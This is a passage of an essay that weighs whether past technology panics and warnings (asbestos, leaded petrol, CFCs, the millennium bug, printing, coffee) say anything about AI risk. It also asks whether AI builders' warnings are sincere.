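A sample drawn from the Pessimists Archive would not be fair. Annotating Andreessen's essay, the essayist Alan Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive.

Lists of past false alarms tend to leave out warnings that proved right, partly because people usually list technologies they still use. *AI risk and survivorship bias* gives the example of airships. Anyone who warned against using them for mass transport was right, but hardly anybody travels by airship now, so people don't think of that warning when they list things that were once feared.

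Asbestos is a much deadlier example. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported on the harm from its dust in 1898. Eight years later, a doctor told a government inquiry that disease was now less likely because factories were taking considerable trouble to stop workers inhaling the dust. Slides published by CCCEP (2015), a British research centre, contain an estimate that the Netherlands would have prevented 34,000 deaths by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993.

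Leaded petrol has a similar history. Several American workers who made the lead additive died in 1924. The following year, doctors including Alice Hamilton, an expert on industrial poisons, warned that the exhaust would endanger the public. Companies went on selling leaded petrol for decades, and it damaged the brains of children across the world. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) lists leaded petrol among nine hazards for which there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

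A sceptic could fairly answer that neither warning was a panic, since an inspector and some doctors raised the alarm and the public mostly ignored them. These cases are therefore poor evidence that popular alarm is reliable, but they do suggest that warnings from people with relevant knowledge should be counted separately from popular alarm.

Some alarms look false only because people acted on them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs, the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987. CHE (2013), an American health network, quotes a United Nations estimate that this has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

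The millennium bug is harder to classify. Programmers feared that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and they spent years repairing them. Little went wrong, so many people remember it as a false alarm. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that spent much less on repairs also had few serious problems, so part of the alarm was probably excessive.

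*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's report, is the most careful attempt to check a list of false alarms. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had alleged that governments regulated a health or environmental risk that wasn't real. The allegation was correct in only four. One was the American campaign of 1976 to vaccinate the public against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the campaign itself caused some deaths. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, as with acid rain, and in another third scientists still didn't know whether it was.

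This doesn't mean that 84 of every 88 warnings are right, because Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it and there was later high confidence that the activity was safe. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism didn't count because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. Most of the panics about novels and radio presumably wouldn't have counted for the same reason. The Scientific Alliance, which is critical of the precautionary principle, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network site that the judgement of "high confidence" was subjective.

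Most of the other chapters in the European Environment Agency's report are about hazards that people should have acted on sooner, because its editors were looking for such cases. Its sample is therefore biased toward real dangers, much as the Pessimists Archive is biased toward false alarms. Still, the 88 cases show that a list of supposed false alarms can contain many real dangers.

### Harmful by whose standards?

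Even with a fair sample, people would disagree about which warnings came true. In *The doomers were right* (2025), the blogger algon33 reviewed some of the standard examples and argued that the predictions had mostly been correct. For instance, machines did put textile workers out of work, and books did make people worse at reciting long poems from memory. People laugh at the warning about books now because they don't miss the skill.

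Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe of the 1470s, complained that cheap printed copies of Ovid were teaching young girls to sin. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* uses him to show that such opponents rarely stop a technology. He was right that printing would spread books he thought wicked, but he lost the argument because later generations didn't share his morals or his financial interest in handwritten manuscripts.

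These examples could support Hanson's view. They suggest that people foresee change quite well but often fail to foresee that their descendants will be content with it, which is why he thinks it is dangerous to let people vote on change. But this applies only to harms that people can come to accept. Asbestos killed people regardless of their values, and extinction would leave no one to accept it.

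### How much a false alarm should count

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to a long online thread that used past fears of coffee as a reason not to fear AI. He tries to work out why anyone finds this persuasive. He argues that a single false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everybody already knew. It could refute someone who was absolutely certain that AI is dangerous, but few people are that certain.

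Perhaps the sceptic means the example to remind people of many other false alarms, such as the panics about marijuana and violent video games. Alexander replies that he could just as easily remind them of tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, which people worried about too little. For this argument to work, the sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doesn't think anyone has.

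He also asks how the examples were found, since a person looking for failed warnings will always find some. If a friend who wants Russia to win a war tells you that it has good tanks, you learn very little, because he could find something good to mention even if Russia were losing in most respects. You would learn more from the same fact if he had picked an aspect of the war at random.

Alexander admits that his own side also argues from single examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That is one case of an expert wrongly calling something impossible, and it is no better evidence about superintelligence than the coffee example.

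Sceptics can argue that a long history of false alarms should lower our trust in alarm generally. Suppose that ten of every 100 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that the public fears nine of those ten but also 45 of the 90 harmless ones. Only nine of the 54 feared technologies, or one in six, are seriously harmful. Learning that the public fears a technology should then raise our estimate of the chance that it is seriously harmful only from 10% to about 17%.

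In this example, false alarms outnumber justified ones by five to one, yet alarm is still evidence of danger. If Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, people would fear all hundred technologies, and the chance that any one of them was harmful would stay at 10%. At worst, then, alarm isn't evidence either way, so a history of panics can't show that AI is safe.

Alexander, as summarised by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), uses a story about a doctor to answer sceptics who criticise people for their past warnings about particular AI systems. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor advises against taking 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. By then the patient has stopped listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor's early warnings weren't failed predictions,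 because he had said only that each dose might be dangerous.

That argument is a good defence of Koppel's warning about systems more powerful than GPT-4, but it has limits. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that each harmless dose should make the doctor slightly more confident that the drug is harmless at any dose. One reader imagined a person who is 99% sure that something will happen within 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. If it hasn't happened after 990 days, she should be only about 50% sure that it will happen in the remaining 10.

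How fast someone's confidence in an AI catastrophe should fall as time passes without one depends on when they expected it. Anyone who expected GPT-5 to kill everyone was wrong, but the prediction that danger will come only from AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything has hardly been tested. A supporter of a pause could, however, keep moving the danger to the next system indefinitely. Andreessen's demand to know what would falsify the worry is therefore reasonable, and supporters who say in advance what would prove them wrong are easier to trust.

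### When the builders are worried

AI may differ from radio because many of the people who build it share the alarm, while Orben's examples include no radio engineers who thought radio might end the world. By 2025, Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said there was a sizeable chance of catastrophe. In 2026, Hubinger warned of extinction, Pachocki hoped for slowdowns, and employees of AI companies petitioned for tools to control the pace of research.

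These people know the technology from the inside, so their warnings are more like Lucy Deane's than like a worried parent's.

People who build a technology have raised false alarms about it too. In 1974 the biologists who had learned to splice DNA halted some of their own experiments for fear of creating new diseases. No such disaster followed, and governments relaxed the rules within a few years. Arguably the biologists were right to check, and their pause was short. Feifer mentions newspaper stories about Silicon Valley parents who were terrified of the screens they had helped to create, so AI developers' fear of their own technology isn't wholly new.

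A comment on *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* suggests a closer parallel. In the early 2000s, some nanotechnology enthusiasts feared that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world and turn it into "grey goo". They expected the technology within about ten years and wanted strict international control of it. Some of them now warn about AI in similar language. The machines never arrived, because building them proved far too difficult. This should make people wary of confident forecasts from the same circle, but AI, by contrast, has been improving faster than most people expected.

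Critics often call the builders' warnings advertising, because a company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may impress investors. Andreessen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb, that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He adds that heads of AI companies could profit from regulation that kept out smaller rivals, and advises people to watch what the builders do and ignore what they say.

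AI companies that warn about the dangers of AI keep building it. We would expect this if they didn't believe their own warnings, but also if they believed them and thought a less careful company would take their place, so we can't judge from this whether they are sincere.

Companies usually deny that their own products are dangerous, which counts against the theory that AI companies' warnings are advertising. The makers of leaded petrol denied that it was harming the public, and Thomas Edison campaigned about the dangers of alternating current, which his competitors sold. AI is a special case because the power that makes it dangerous is also what customers pay for, so a vague warning about how powerful it will become could well help to sell it. But a request for governments to slow the whole industry down is much harder to explain as advertising.

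If the warnings were mainly for show, the people building AI should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon's account of his former colleagues suggests that they sound more frightened in private, though it needs support from others who have worked there. Advertising also doesn't easily explain why some employees who signed July's petition withheld their names, since an anonymous signature does nothing for the signer's reputation.
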